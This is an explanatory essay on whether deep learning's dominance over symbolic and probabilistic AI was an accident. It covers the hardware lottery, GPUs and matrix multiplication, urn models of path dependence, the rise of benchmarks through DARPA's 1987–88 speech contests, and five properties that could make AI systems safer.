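# Was the Dominance of Deep Learning an Accident, and Were Safer Alternatives Neglected?

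## What would it mean for deep learning's success to be an accident?

Almost all of today's advanced artificial intelligence, including chatbots, image recognition and machine translation, uses deep learning. Developers take a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units, and train it on data. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small corrections to the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs are good. For much of its history, deep learning was unfashionable. Symbolic AI, in which a computer reasons with facts and rules that people have mostly written out, won acclaim and funding in the 1980s. By the 2000s many researchers preferred statistical methods with tidier mathematics, but deep learning overtook all of these approaches after 2012.

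Historians and researchers disagree about how much deep learning succeeded on merit and how much because it happened to suit the chips, data and funding available at the time. The disagreement also matters for safety, because some researchers think the field passed over approaches that would have produced systems people could understand and control more easily.

### Three ways of building an AI system

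*Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Each unit in the network computes its output from a weighted average of its inputs, and the weights start out random. When a training image shows a "2", the training procedure strengthens the connections that push towards the answer "2" and weakens the ones that push towards other answers. The usual procedure, backpropagation, starts at the last layer of units and works backwards, computing for each weight whether a slightly higher value would have improved the answer. Nobody writes down rules for recognising a "2", and what the network learns is spread across its weights. A network is "deep" if it has many layers. A language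 model is a neural network trained in this way to predict text.

In symbolic AI, people write down the knowledge a program uses. The approach peaked with expert systems, which encoded knowledge of a field such as law or medicine as rules. The most ambitious project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense. By 2017 his team had entered 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

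A probabilistic model describes how chance and other causes might have produced the data, so that a computer can infer causes from data. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has flu, and that 90 per cent of people with flu cough, as do 10 per cent of people without it. Among 1,000 people, 9 cough with flu and 99 cough without it, so a coughing person has flu with probability 9/108, or about 8 per cent. Graphical models extend this reasoning to many linked variables, and probabilistic programs express the models as code. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, observed that such models could often do better than deep learning when data were scarce.

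People also combine the approaches. A neurosymbolic system joins trained networks to explicit rules, logic or code, as OpenAI did in a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube. But for decades the symbolic and neural camps competed for the same funding, and Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, describe neural networks as long "mocked and ostracized" by the symbolic side. Favour swung several times:

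| Years | In favour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1960s | Symbolic AI and simple neural networks, as rivals | A workshop at Dartmouth College launches the field; Frank Rosenblatt builds the perceptron, the first neural network |
| 1970s | Neither | Government funding dries up in the first "AI winter" |
| Early 1980s | Symbolic AI | Investors back expert systems |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Neural networks, for a while | A 1986 paper popularises backpropagation; the expert-systems market crashes |
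| Mid-1990s to 2011 | Statistical methods, including graphical models and support vector machines | Support vector machines win the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2010 and 2011 |
| 2012 to 2019 | Deep learning | The neural network AlexNet wins ImageNet with 15 per cent errors, against 26 per cent for the runner-up |
| 2020 to December 2026 | Deep learning, at far larger scale | Language models become general-purpose assistants and agents |

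(A support vector machine sorts examples into categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.)

The past reversals in the table show that a leading method can fall, but they are poor evidence about which one will, or when. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, suggested that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end. Her magazine, MIT Technology Review, had tracked the words in 25 years of research abstracts and found that the field periodically converges on a new idea. Almost eight years later, deep learning has not been displaced.

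### Three claims inside one word

People who call deep learning's success an accident may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

People who call deep learning's success an accident may mean that its timing could have differed, which is easy to support. AlexNet closely resembled the networks that Yann LeCun was training in the 1990s, but it was much larger. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, while a network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. As Understanding AI points out, LeCun had neither the chips nor enough images to train a network as large as AlexNet. If the chips and images had arrived five years earlier or later, the boom probably would have too.

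People who call deep learning's success an accident may mean that another approach could have matured first, with deep learning arriving later as a challenger or a component. Evidence for this would be a rival that lacked only things people could have supplied at the time, such as programmers, funding or a suitable chip.

Or they may mean that a different approach could have stayed dominant through December 2026. That would have taken more than early luck, because the rival would also have had to keep its lead once computing was cheap and web-scale data existed, when somebody was bound to try a very large neural network. Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery" is the idea that a method can win because it suits the available hardware and software. It supports the claims about timing and order more readily than the claim about lasting dominance. Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" says that general methods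 which exploit growing computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge, which is mainly an argument against lasting dominance by any approach other than deep learning.

### How inevitable are successful results?

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question for decades. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking (2000) asked whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least implicitly contain the same results. Inevitabilists answer yes and contingentists answer no. A result is contingent if it could well have been different had earlier circumstances changed slightly.

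*Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (Martin 2013) sets out the extremes of the debate. Andrew Pickering held that twentieth-century physics could have been no less successful without quarks. Sheldon Glashow held that intelligent aliens would arrive at laws equivalent to ours. Hacking took a middle position. He held that the questions scientists find worth asking depend on history, but that once they get a satisfactory answer from nature, that answer is in a sense inevitable.

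Hacking's position is plausible when applied to AI. Around 2012, many researchers were asking how to sort a million photographs into a thousand categories. That focus may have been contingent, since they could have been asking how to build a program that justifies its diagnoses. But large neural networks were probably bound to do best at sorting the photographs.

Hacking also pointed out that the inevitabilist's thesis can become trivial. If "successful" science means science with the same questions, instruments and assumptions as ours, then of course it gets the same results. The same problem can arise with "successful AI". Dotan and Milli argue that commitment to a type of model brings with it a view of which problems matter and what counts as solving them better. Someone who measures success by accuracy on tasks with abundant data and computing power has gone a long way towards choosing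 deep learning before comparing it with anything else. Contingentism is in one respect easier to defend for AI than for physics, because a type of model is not a theory about the world. Two types of model can both work without contradicting each other, whereas it is hard to see how physics with quarks and physics without them could both be right.

Martin borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Beatty that clarifies the three claims. An outcome is contingent *upon* something if changing that thing would have changed the outcome, even if the whole process was predictable. It is contingent *per se* if the same starting point could have led to different outcomes. "No video games, no cheap graphics chips, no AlexNet in 2012" is a claim of the first kind, which historians can investigate by tracing causes. Nobody can rerun the history of AI from 1956 to test a claim of the second kind.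 Changing a cause may also change only how a science reaches a result, and not the result itself, so we can infer little about lasting dominance from evidence about timing.

Some contingentists make much bolder claims. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, treats science as a search over possible frameworks, each with a score C that combines what it fails to predict, how hard it is to compute with and how far it obscures the structure of nature. Researchers take whatever nearby step lowers C most, so they can end up in a framework that no small change improves, even though a distant one, f\*, has a lower C. Mabrok thinks science is almost certainly in that position. The picture is coherent, but a critic of deep learning has to show that a better f\* exists and say which one it is, and the picture assumes both.

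### Arthur's competing technologies

Economists call a process path dependent if early events, sometimes small ones, change which later outcomes are likely. W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known model of path dependence, first in a working paper and later in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

The working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. The more people drive on one side, the more reason others have to drive there too. At first drivers use both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and soon everyone drives on that side, even though it was not inherently better.

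Arthur's model adds preferences. Suppose technologies A and B compete, half the adopters prefer A by 4 units of payoff and half prefer B by 4, they arrive in random order, and each adoption makes a technology worth 1 unit more to everyone who comes later. At first, adopters choose the technology they prefer. Once A leads by 5 adoptions, its advantage outweighs the preference for B, and everyone who comes later chooses A. The same holds for B. With these numbers, each technology wins half the time, after 25 choices on average. If those who prefer B do so by only 1 unit, A is better overall. A then needs a lead of only 2 to win all later adopters, while B still needs 5. This raises A's chance of winning from 1/2 to 5/7, but the worse technology still wins with probability 2/7.

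Arthur's main historical example is the car engine. Steam, electricity and petrol were all in contention in the 1890s, and petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of the steam cars of the day. Arthur suggested that steam, properly developed, might have been preferable, but his evidence is limited. He cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, which makes steam competitive but not clearly better. Other economists have disputed claims that the winners in such cases were inefficient. Electric motors have since returned to cars, so lock-in need not be permanent.

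The model also has limits that matter for AI. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. They can also share it when they suit different materials, as two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did until the 1920s.

### An urn with one red and one black ball

The simplest model of path dependence is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, add another of the same colour, and repeat.

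The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. If that is also red, the third is red with probability 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the probability of three heads in a row with a fair coin. After three reds, the urn holds four reds and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 4/5, even though red is no better than black.

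*The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that, starting from the original two balls, the share of red always settles at some value, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After three reds, black ends up with the majority in only 1 history out of 16. Red will therefore probably keep its majority, but its final share could be 60 per cent or 97 per cent.

The reason is that draws from this urn don't, on average, push the share of red up or down. Let x be the current share of red, f(x) the probability that the next ball is red, and N the number of balls. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994) uses the fact that a draw shifts the share on average by roughly (f(x) − x)/N. In this urn f(x) always equals x, so the average shift is zero. Each draw also moves the share less as the number of balls grows. With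 five balls, four of them red, one more draw moves the share of red from 80 per cent to 83 or 67. With 5,000 balls, it moves the share by less than a fiftieth of a percentage point. The share therefore drifts early on and then settles at whatever value it has reached.

Suppose instead that a colour's chance grows with the square of its number. Four reds against one black then give red a probability of 16/17, which is above its share of 4/5. The colour that is ahead tends to get further ahead, and a colour's share is stable only at 0 or 1. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* gives the general rule for chances proportional to the number of balls raised to a power p. If p is below 1 the shares even out, if it is exactly 1 they settle at random values, and if it is above 1 one colour gets all but a finite number of the balls. When p is above 1, a small lead in a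 large urn is nearly permanent. A colour with 52 per cent of the balls, for example, will almost certainly never fall back to 51. According to *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, for one colour to eventually receive every new ball, the weight f(n) of a colour that holds n balls must grow fast enough for the sum of 1/f(n) over all n to be finite. The square meets this condition, but a weight of n × log(n + 1) does not, although it also grows more than proportionally, and under that weight both colours go on receiving balls for ever.

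An urn model can also represent the view that the outcome was inevitable. If every draw adds balls of both colours, in fixed numbers that depend on the colour drawn, the shares of the two colours always converge to the same values. In one of Mailler's examples, they approach about 37 and 63 per cent, whether the urn starts with one ball of each colour or with a million red balls and one black.

AI development certainly involves feedback. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes AI models, development tools, training data, benchmarks (shared tests that rank methods by a score) and engineers' skills as reinforcing one another. Which urn AI resembles depends on how strong this feedback is and whether it levels off. Both are empirical questions that cannot be settled mathematically.

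Deep learning's record of success cannot by itself show whether it won through merit or luck. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which talent produces success, there is a path-dependent model that predicts exactly the same history, and vice versa. For example, the plain urn can be matched by a coin whose hidden bias is chosen once at random. If each toss adds a red ball for heads and a black one for tails, the results have exactly the same statistics as the urn's. Somebody who sees only the sequence of colours cannot tell whether red had an advantage from the start or just got lucky early. A list of deep learning's victories since 2012, however long, has the same limitation. Separating merit from luck requires evidence about the resources each method had and how well it performs when resources are equal.

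### What "safer" means

Martin recounts Hacking's observation that people who argue that something need not have existed often go on to say that it is bad, and then that it should be changed. The argument that safer kinds of AI were neglected follows the same steps. These steps are independent, so deep learning could have won by luck and still be the safest option available.

"Safer" here means five properties. A program that controls an insulin pump can illustrate them all.

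1. People can read the system. An engineer can work out from its internal parts why it chose a dose. IEEE Spectrum called deep-learning systems black boxes in 2021 and said that neurosymbolic ones let users see how the AI reached its conclusions.
2. People can state what it should do. They can write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Never deliver more than this dose in an hour" is easy to specify, and "keep the patient well" is not.
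3. People can prove that it does so. Formal verification produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every input the proof covers, including those that nobody tested.
4. People can trust its stated uncertainty. When the program reports 90 per cent confidence it is right about nine times in ten, and its confidence drops when a patient is unlike any in its data.
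5. People can limit its actions. A mechanical stop on the pump caps the dose whatever the program computes.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A readable rule can prescribe a fatal dose, and a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may be wrong. The mechanical stop works just as well on a neural network that nobody understands.

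## Did the available hardware decide the outcome?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which introduced the term, Sara Hooker argued that the available hardware has often decided which ideas win in computing, because a new idea needs many things to go right at once and can fail if one is missing.

Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a mechanical computer that could in principle carry out any calculation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making the components precisely enough. About a century later, engineers rediscovered his main ideas and had the electronics to show that the ideas worked.

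Hooker's main example is deep learning, which she says lost the lottery for a long time. By her account, researchers had invented backpropagation by 1963, and in 1989 they combined it with convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Most of the field still took decades to accept deep learning. She blames the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, which handles complicated instructions well but sits idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. She also blames software, because until the mid-1990s AI students had to master Lisp or Prolog, two programming languages that suit logic but make neural networks awkward to write.

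LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and was trained on CPUs, so Hooker goes too far when she writes that it simply wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on them. CPUs did limit the size of networks, but an organisation with enough money could still train large ones. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a very large network that learned to recognise cats. A year later *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* described how to train networks of that size with a small number of graphics chips.

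In both examples the good idea eventually succeeded, so they are evidence that hardware can delay a better idea, but not that it can block one permanently. Hooker concedes that evidence of permanent blocking is scarce, because it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### Why matrix multiplication suits a chip

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming in by a table of weights.

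Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products. Yet the calculation involves only 3n² numbers, which are the two matrices going in and the one coming out. Each number therefore supports about 2n/3 operations. For n = 4,096, that is 137 billion operations on 50 million numbers, or about 2,700 operations per number. (A real chip can't hold whole matrices next to its arithmetic units, so it fetches some numbers more than once, but the ratio stays high.)

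The ratio of operations to numbers fetched matters because fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it by another. A chip can keep thousands of arithmetic units busy if it can do thousands of operations with each number it fetches, but most of the units sit idle if it can do only two.

A neural network's ratio depends on how many examples the chip processes together. When a single training example passes through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the chip uses each weight once and performs about 2 operations per number. When 192 examples pass through together, it uses each weight 192 times and the ratio rises to about 350. This is one reason developers train networks on batches of examples.

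Logical search works very differently. The program picks a rule, follows its consequences, and backs up to try another when it gets stuck. It jumps around in memory, does little arithmetic at each location, and must finish each step before it can determine the next.

Sampling methods, which are widely used in probabilistic inference, often have a similar problem. A typical sampler starts with a guess about what caused the data, makes a random change, accepts or rejects it, and repeats this thousands of times. A parallel chip can run 1,000 samplers at once, but each one starts from a poor guess and needs many steps to find good ones. A thousand runs of 1,000 steps are therefore often much less useful than one run of a million steps.

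Neural network training is sequential too, since each correction to the weights depends on the one before. But each correction requires a huge number of identical operations that a chip can do in parallel.

### How graphics chips came to train neural networks

Chipmakers built graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, which repeat the same simple calculations for huge numbers of points and pixels. A GPU devotes a larger share of its transistors to arithmetic than a CPU does, and a smaller share to storing recent data and handling branches. Researchers had experimented with neural networks on GPUs since at least 2004. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) showed how much larger the networks could become.

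The comparable networks they found in recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train one with 100 million. Their main obstacle was moving data. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a GPU took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the graphics card. So they kept all the weights on the card throughout training, sent the training examples over in large chunks, and processed 192 at a time.

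With a network of 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core CPU took more than a day. The GPU was between 12 and 72 times faster, with the largest gains for the largest networks. Training a four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. Three years later, AlexNet's developers trained it on two GPUs.

Raina and colleagues used a sampling method to train "deep belief networks", which learn a probabilistic model of the data one layer at a time. The method, Gibbs sampling, repeatedly sets each unit at random given the current values of the others. It ran well on a GPU because units in the same layer don't affect each other directly, so the chip could sample a whole layer with one matrix multiplication. When the researchers tried a design with many small matrices instead of a few large ones, the GPU's advantage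 fell to about 10 times. The chip was suited to large matrices, which some sampling methods use.

Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs in AI a "hardware fluke". The term is fair in that nobody designed GPUs for neural networks, but Nvidia had deliberately made its chips programmable for purposes other than graphics. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind credit this to a bet by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which succeeded when AlexNet appeared.

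### What it costs to try something else

Once engineers have tuned chips and software for one kind of calculation, researchers who want a different kind are at a disadvantage. Paul Barham and Michael Isard argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that this disadvantage was holding back research, drawing on their experience with capsule networks.

A capsule network is a neural network whose units, called capsules, each output several numbers instead of one. These numbers can describe the position and tilt of part of an object, and capsules that represent parts vote on which larger object they belong to. Barham and Isard found that the calculations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs, because GPU software relied on a small set of hand-tuned routines and none of them suited capsules. The best workaround was to rearrange the calculation until the existing routines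 could handle it, which meant copying about 100 times more data than necessary. Tools that write new routines automatically were unreliable. In one test on an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching produced code that was still eight times too slow.

It's doubtful that capsule networks would have won with better tools. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang (2018), made training 2.2 times faster with one of the automatic tools, so part of the handicap was fixable. According to Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, the first capsule networks did very well on simple images, with fewer weights than comparable networks and more robustness when the images were shifted or distorted. But Gu (2021) disputed the robustness advantage in *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network*. Poor hardware support made capsule networks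 harder to test, but they may also have had less to offer than their supporters hoped.

Hooker later helped measure the penalty more broadly in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which tested more than 60 functions from each of three popular machine learning libraries on a GPU and on a TPU, a chip Google designed for neural networks. The study counted a function as failing if it did not run or failed some of its tests.

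| Library | Functions failing on GPU | Functions failing on TPU | Working functions that were slower on TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

About 81 per cent of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU, and one that finds the sorted order of a list took about 6,000 times as long. These were short tests, so fixed steps such as preparing code for the chip took up a larger share of the time than they would in a long training run. Even so, GPUs and TPUs both suit deep learning, and a method that suited neither would probably face a larger slowdown.

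JAX is the exception in the table, and it shows that the penalty depends largely on how the software is engineered. Google built JAX with TPUs in mind, on a compiler that translates the same program for different chips, and almost everything in it ran on both types of chip.

The other results describe software from 2022 and early 2023. PyTorch has since added a compiler that writes GPU routines automatically, which is part of what Barham and Isard wanted. More recent worries are often about competition within deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that chips optimised for transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, in which a network drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps. Text diffusion also uses large neural networks, so hardware that favoured one over the other would not explain why deep learning beat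 symbolic AI.

### When symbolic AI had its own machines

In the 1980s, people spent heavily on building computers specially for symbolic AI. If suitable hardware decided the outcome, symbolic AI should have pulled ahead then.

A Lisp machine was a single-user computer with a processor designed to run Lisp. In a symbolic program, the same variable may hold a number, a word or a list, so the computer must keep checking which type it holds. A Lisp machine stored a type label with every item in memory, and its hardware checked the label while carrying out the operation. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sold these machines for tens of thousands of dollars each. The market for them collapsed in the late 1980s, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as fast for less money.

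Japan's government made a larger investment in its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent more than 50 billion yen (several hundred million dollars) over about a decade. The planners expected future computers to work by logical inference on many processors in parallel. Their engineers first built single-user machines for logic programming and then a series of "parallel inference machines", the largest of which had 512 processors. They also created a language, KL1, to program the parallel machines.

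The machines worked, and a theorem prover that ran on them settled some open questions in algebra. But the project did not produce the intelligent computers its planners had described, and industry did not adopt its designs. One reason, as with Lisp machines, was that mass-produced processors improved too quickly for special ones to keep up. Another was that logical search is hard to run in parallel. To make KL1 efficient, its designers left out Prolog's automatic backtracking, so programmers had to organise much of the search themselves. Programs also needed knowledge to reason with, which faster inference did not supply.

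Hooker lists the Fifth Generation project among the specialised machines of the period that favoured logic languages and suited neural networks poorly. Her list also includes the Connection Machine of 1985, whose maker went bankrupt after it lost its funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. For much of the 1980s, then, the hardware lottery favoured symbolic AI.

Symbolic AI had suitable hardware even if Lisp machines failed for economic reasons. Processor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, so any special-purpose computer risked being overtaken by the next ordinary one. The ordinary processors that beat Lisp machines were good at branching and jumping around in memory, which symbolic programs need, so symbolic AI benefited from the increase without paying for special chips. Faster search made chess programs play much better. Expert systems gained far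 less, because their main limit was the time people took to write the rules, such as the 24.5 million written by Cyc's staff.

Hardware is a poor explanation for the decline of expert systems, but a better one for the slow progress of probabilistic methods, many of which need a great deal of computation and could not easily use GPUs.

### Were graphics chips a lucky fit?

The timing involved some luck. Engineers built chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker notes that these were short-lived because there was no consumer market to pay for them. Gamers later paid for the development of graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks. Without the gaming market, researchers might have waited years longer for suitable hardware or needed budgets like Google's.

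The general direction of chip design owed much less to luck. Raina and colleagues had already pointed out by 2009 that power consumption was limiting the speed of single processors, and that manufacturers were adding more processors to each chip instead. From then on, a method could get much faster only if it could use many processors at once, and this would have been true even if nobody had played video games. It is also not entirely a coincidence that games and neural networks suit the same chip. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of each point by a small matrix, and neural networks also rely on matrix multiplication.

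Feedback between hardware and algorithms then widened the gap. In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a cycle in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies build even more specialised chips for them. They also present the opposing view, that deep learning "won fair and square" by delivering results on big hardware. Both accounts can be true, because efficient parallel arithmetic gave neural networks an advantage that didn't depend on luck, and investment in chips and software then made that advantage larger than physics alone would have.

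The physical advantage also extends beyond neural networks to any method that does a lot of identical arithmetic on data it can reuse. A rival that can't be put in that form needs a different chip, which Hooker reports typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Manufacturers will rarely spend that on a method with no paying customers, so in practice most rivals depend on how well they can run on existing chips.

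### Running probabilistic programs on the same chips

Probabilistic programs now run quite well on GPUs. The first step was to rewrite standard samplers in a form that GPUs can handle. *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro* (2019) did this for NUTS, a widely used sampler, with an iterative version that JAX could compile from end to end.

*Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents GenJAX, a probabilistic programming language built on JAX. A programmer can write a model or an inference method for a single case, and the compiler turns it into one that handles many cases in parallel. In a simple test, estimating a coin's bias from 50 flips, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 for handwritten code and 0.151 for NumPyro.

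A harder test used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Running the game forwards is easy, but finding a board that could have produced a given one is a huge search problem, because a 512-by-512 board has 2^262,144 possible predecessors. Becker and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, as in the 2009 experiments. Updating one cell at a time would have left most of the GPU idle, so they divided the board into groups of cells that don't directly affect each other and updated each group together. On a 1,024-by-1,024 board, 500 rounds took about 2.8 seconds on a consumer graphics card. When they ran the inferred board forwards one step, about 93 per cent of the cells matched the target.

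The GPU's advantage grew with the size of the problem, as it had for neural networks. The GPU was 1.5 times faster than a CPU on a 32-by-32 board and 17 times faster on a 512-by-512 one. *GPU-accelerated Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Ghavami, 2025) used a similar grouping trick to speed up Gibbs sampling. It sped up sampling by up to 144 times on Bayesian networks, a common type of graphical model, and by even more on models whose variables are linked in a regular pattern.

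GPUs still restrict what programs people can write. When a GenJAX program reaches a random choice between two branches, the chip runs both and throws one result away. With ten such choices nested inside one another, the chip might have to run 1,024 paths to use one. Programmers also have to fix the maximum length of every loop in advance. That rules out some of the most flexible probabilistic programs, in which the amount of computation depends on what the program infers as it runs.

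Some of the remaining penalty comes from immature software. *Probabilistic Programming with Low-Level, High-Performance GPU Programmable Inference* (Chung, 2025) describes a system that gives programmers direct control of the GPU and runs one kind of parallel Gibbs sampling 5.7 times faster than a JAX version. Logic programming is also moving to GPUs. The University of Illinois Chicago laboratory EVL (2026) announced that an MIT workshop had selected a paper on using GPUs to speed up Datalog, a relative of Prolog.

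These results suggest that hardware once kept probabilistic methods from competing, but they weaken the claim that it still does. GenJAX came seventeen years after the GPU experiments of 2009, and during that time deep learning attracted most of the software, users and money. But GenJAX's developers tested it on curve fitting, a board game and locating a robot on a map. Nobody has shown that a probabilistic program would match a language model given the same number of chips.

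### Chips built for something else

A few groups are still developing hardware for other kinds of computation. In 2025 Extropic, an American start-up, described a chip whose circuits produce random samples directly instead of simulating chance with ordinary arithmetic. In the company's simulations, such a chip generated simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU would need. If the saving holds for larger problems, sampling could become the operation that hardware performs efficiently, as matrix multiplication is now.

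Brain-inspired chips save energy in another way, because their artificial neurons send signals only when something changes, while a GPU usually recalculates everything. Intel's Hala Point, a research system announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion of these neurons on 1,152 chips. It mostly runs a different kind of neural network, but the network's knowledge is still spread across connection strengths. If brain-inspired chips had won the hardware lottery, AI might use much less electricity, but it would probably be no easier to understand.

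## Did data and benchmarks decide the outcome?

Suitable chips let researchers run a method, but the researchers still had to decide whether it worked. Since the late 1980s they have mostly used benchmarks to decide. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts of a typical benchmark: a prediction problem, data divided into training and test examples, a measure such as accuracy, and a public ranking.

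In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that this habit prepared the field for deep learning. By their account, AI researchers before 1987 pursued rival theories of intelligence with little outside checking. Researchers then began ranking methods by their predictive accuracy on benchmarks, and several kinds of method thrived until 2011. From 2012, neural networks kept scoring highest as they grew, and the field narrowed to this one approach, becoming a "monoculture".

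The two sociologists interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the tests, and read archives from the symbolic era. They also searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues for keywords linked to five approaches, and estimated how quickly papers on each appeared. The rate for neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing quickly, the other approaches' share of papers shrank.

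These counts show when the field turned to deep learning but not why, since cheap GPUs, large datasets and corporate funding all arrived at about the same time. They also start in 1993, too late to show symbolic AI losing its lead. Koch and Peterson base their account of that decline on archives and on people's memories of events three decades earlier, and many of the leading figures had since died.

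### Why DARPA wanted a score

From the early 1960s, DARPA gave a few AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its first computing programmes, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" By the 1980s, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, grantees avoided embarrassing each other in front of the manager, who had to watch the speakers for signs of nervousness.

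Researchers usually demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as moving simulated blocks, and success on these rarely carried over to harder ones. Expert systems did useful work on narrow tasks but could fail absurdly outside them. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had entered the fact that men can't have it.

Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and American funding for it largely stopped until the mid-1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would show the agency what it was getting for its money. Teams would transcribe recordings that their systems had never processed. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every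 team would have to share its methods.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

The test sentences were questions and commands that a naval officer might give a computer, drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Two teams took part in 1987.

Carnegie Mellon University's system, ANGEL, relied heavily on knowledge that people had written down. The university's team used more than 150 rules to build a dictionary of possible pronunciations, according to a paper in DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop that March. One rule allowed "Columbia" to end in either "bi-a" or "bya". ANGEL labelled the sounds in a recording and searched the dictionary for words that matched.

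BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden states, roughly the parts of each sound. Each state produces acoustic patterns with certain probabilities, which the computer learns from recordings and their transcripts. Given a new recording, it looks for the words that maximise P(recording | words) × P(words). Suppose a recording has probability 0.03 if the speaker said "chips" and 0.02 if the speaker said "ships", but "ships" is ten times as likely in a naval question. The computer then chooses "ships", because its relative score is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, compared with 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 for "chips".

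Koch and Peterson report that BBN's model won narrowly in 1987. Five more teams joined in 1988, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively.

The 1987 result was weaker evidence than it sounds, because BBN and Carnegie Mellon tested their systems on different sentences and speakers. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes how the US National Bureau of Standards organised the tests. In March 1987 BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, whose voices its system had already been trained on. About a month later Carnegie Mellon reported results on 100 other sentences from ten other speakers, taken from material meant for systems that had to understand any speaker.

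BBN's final report, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry et al., 1989), estimated that a system made two to three times as many errors when it had to recognise any speaker as when it had learned the speaker's voice. The choice of speakers mattered too. In early 1987 BBN's system got 98.2 per cent of words right for two people recorded at BBN, but only 89.9 per cent for four people recorded at Texas Instruments. A narrow win under these conditions gave little evidence about whether statistics were better than rules.

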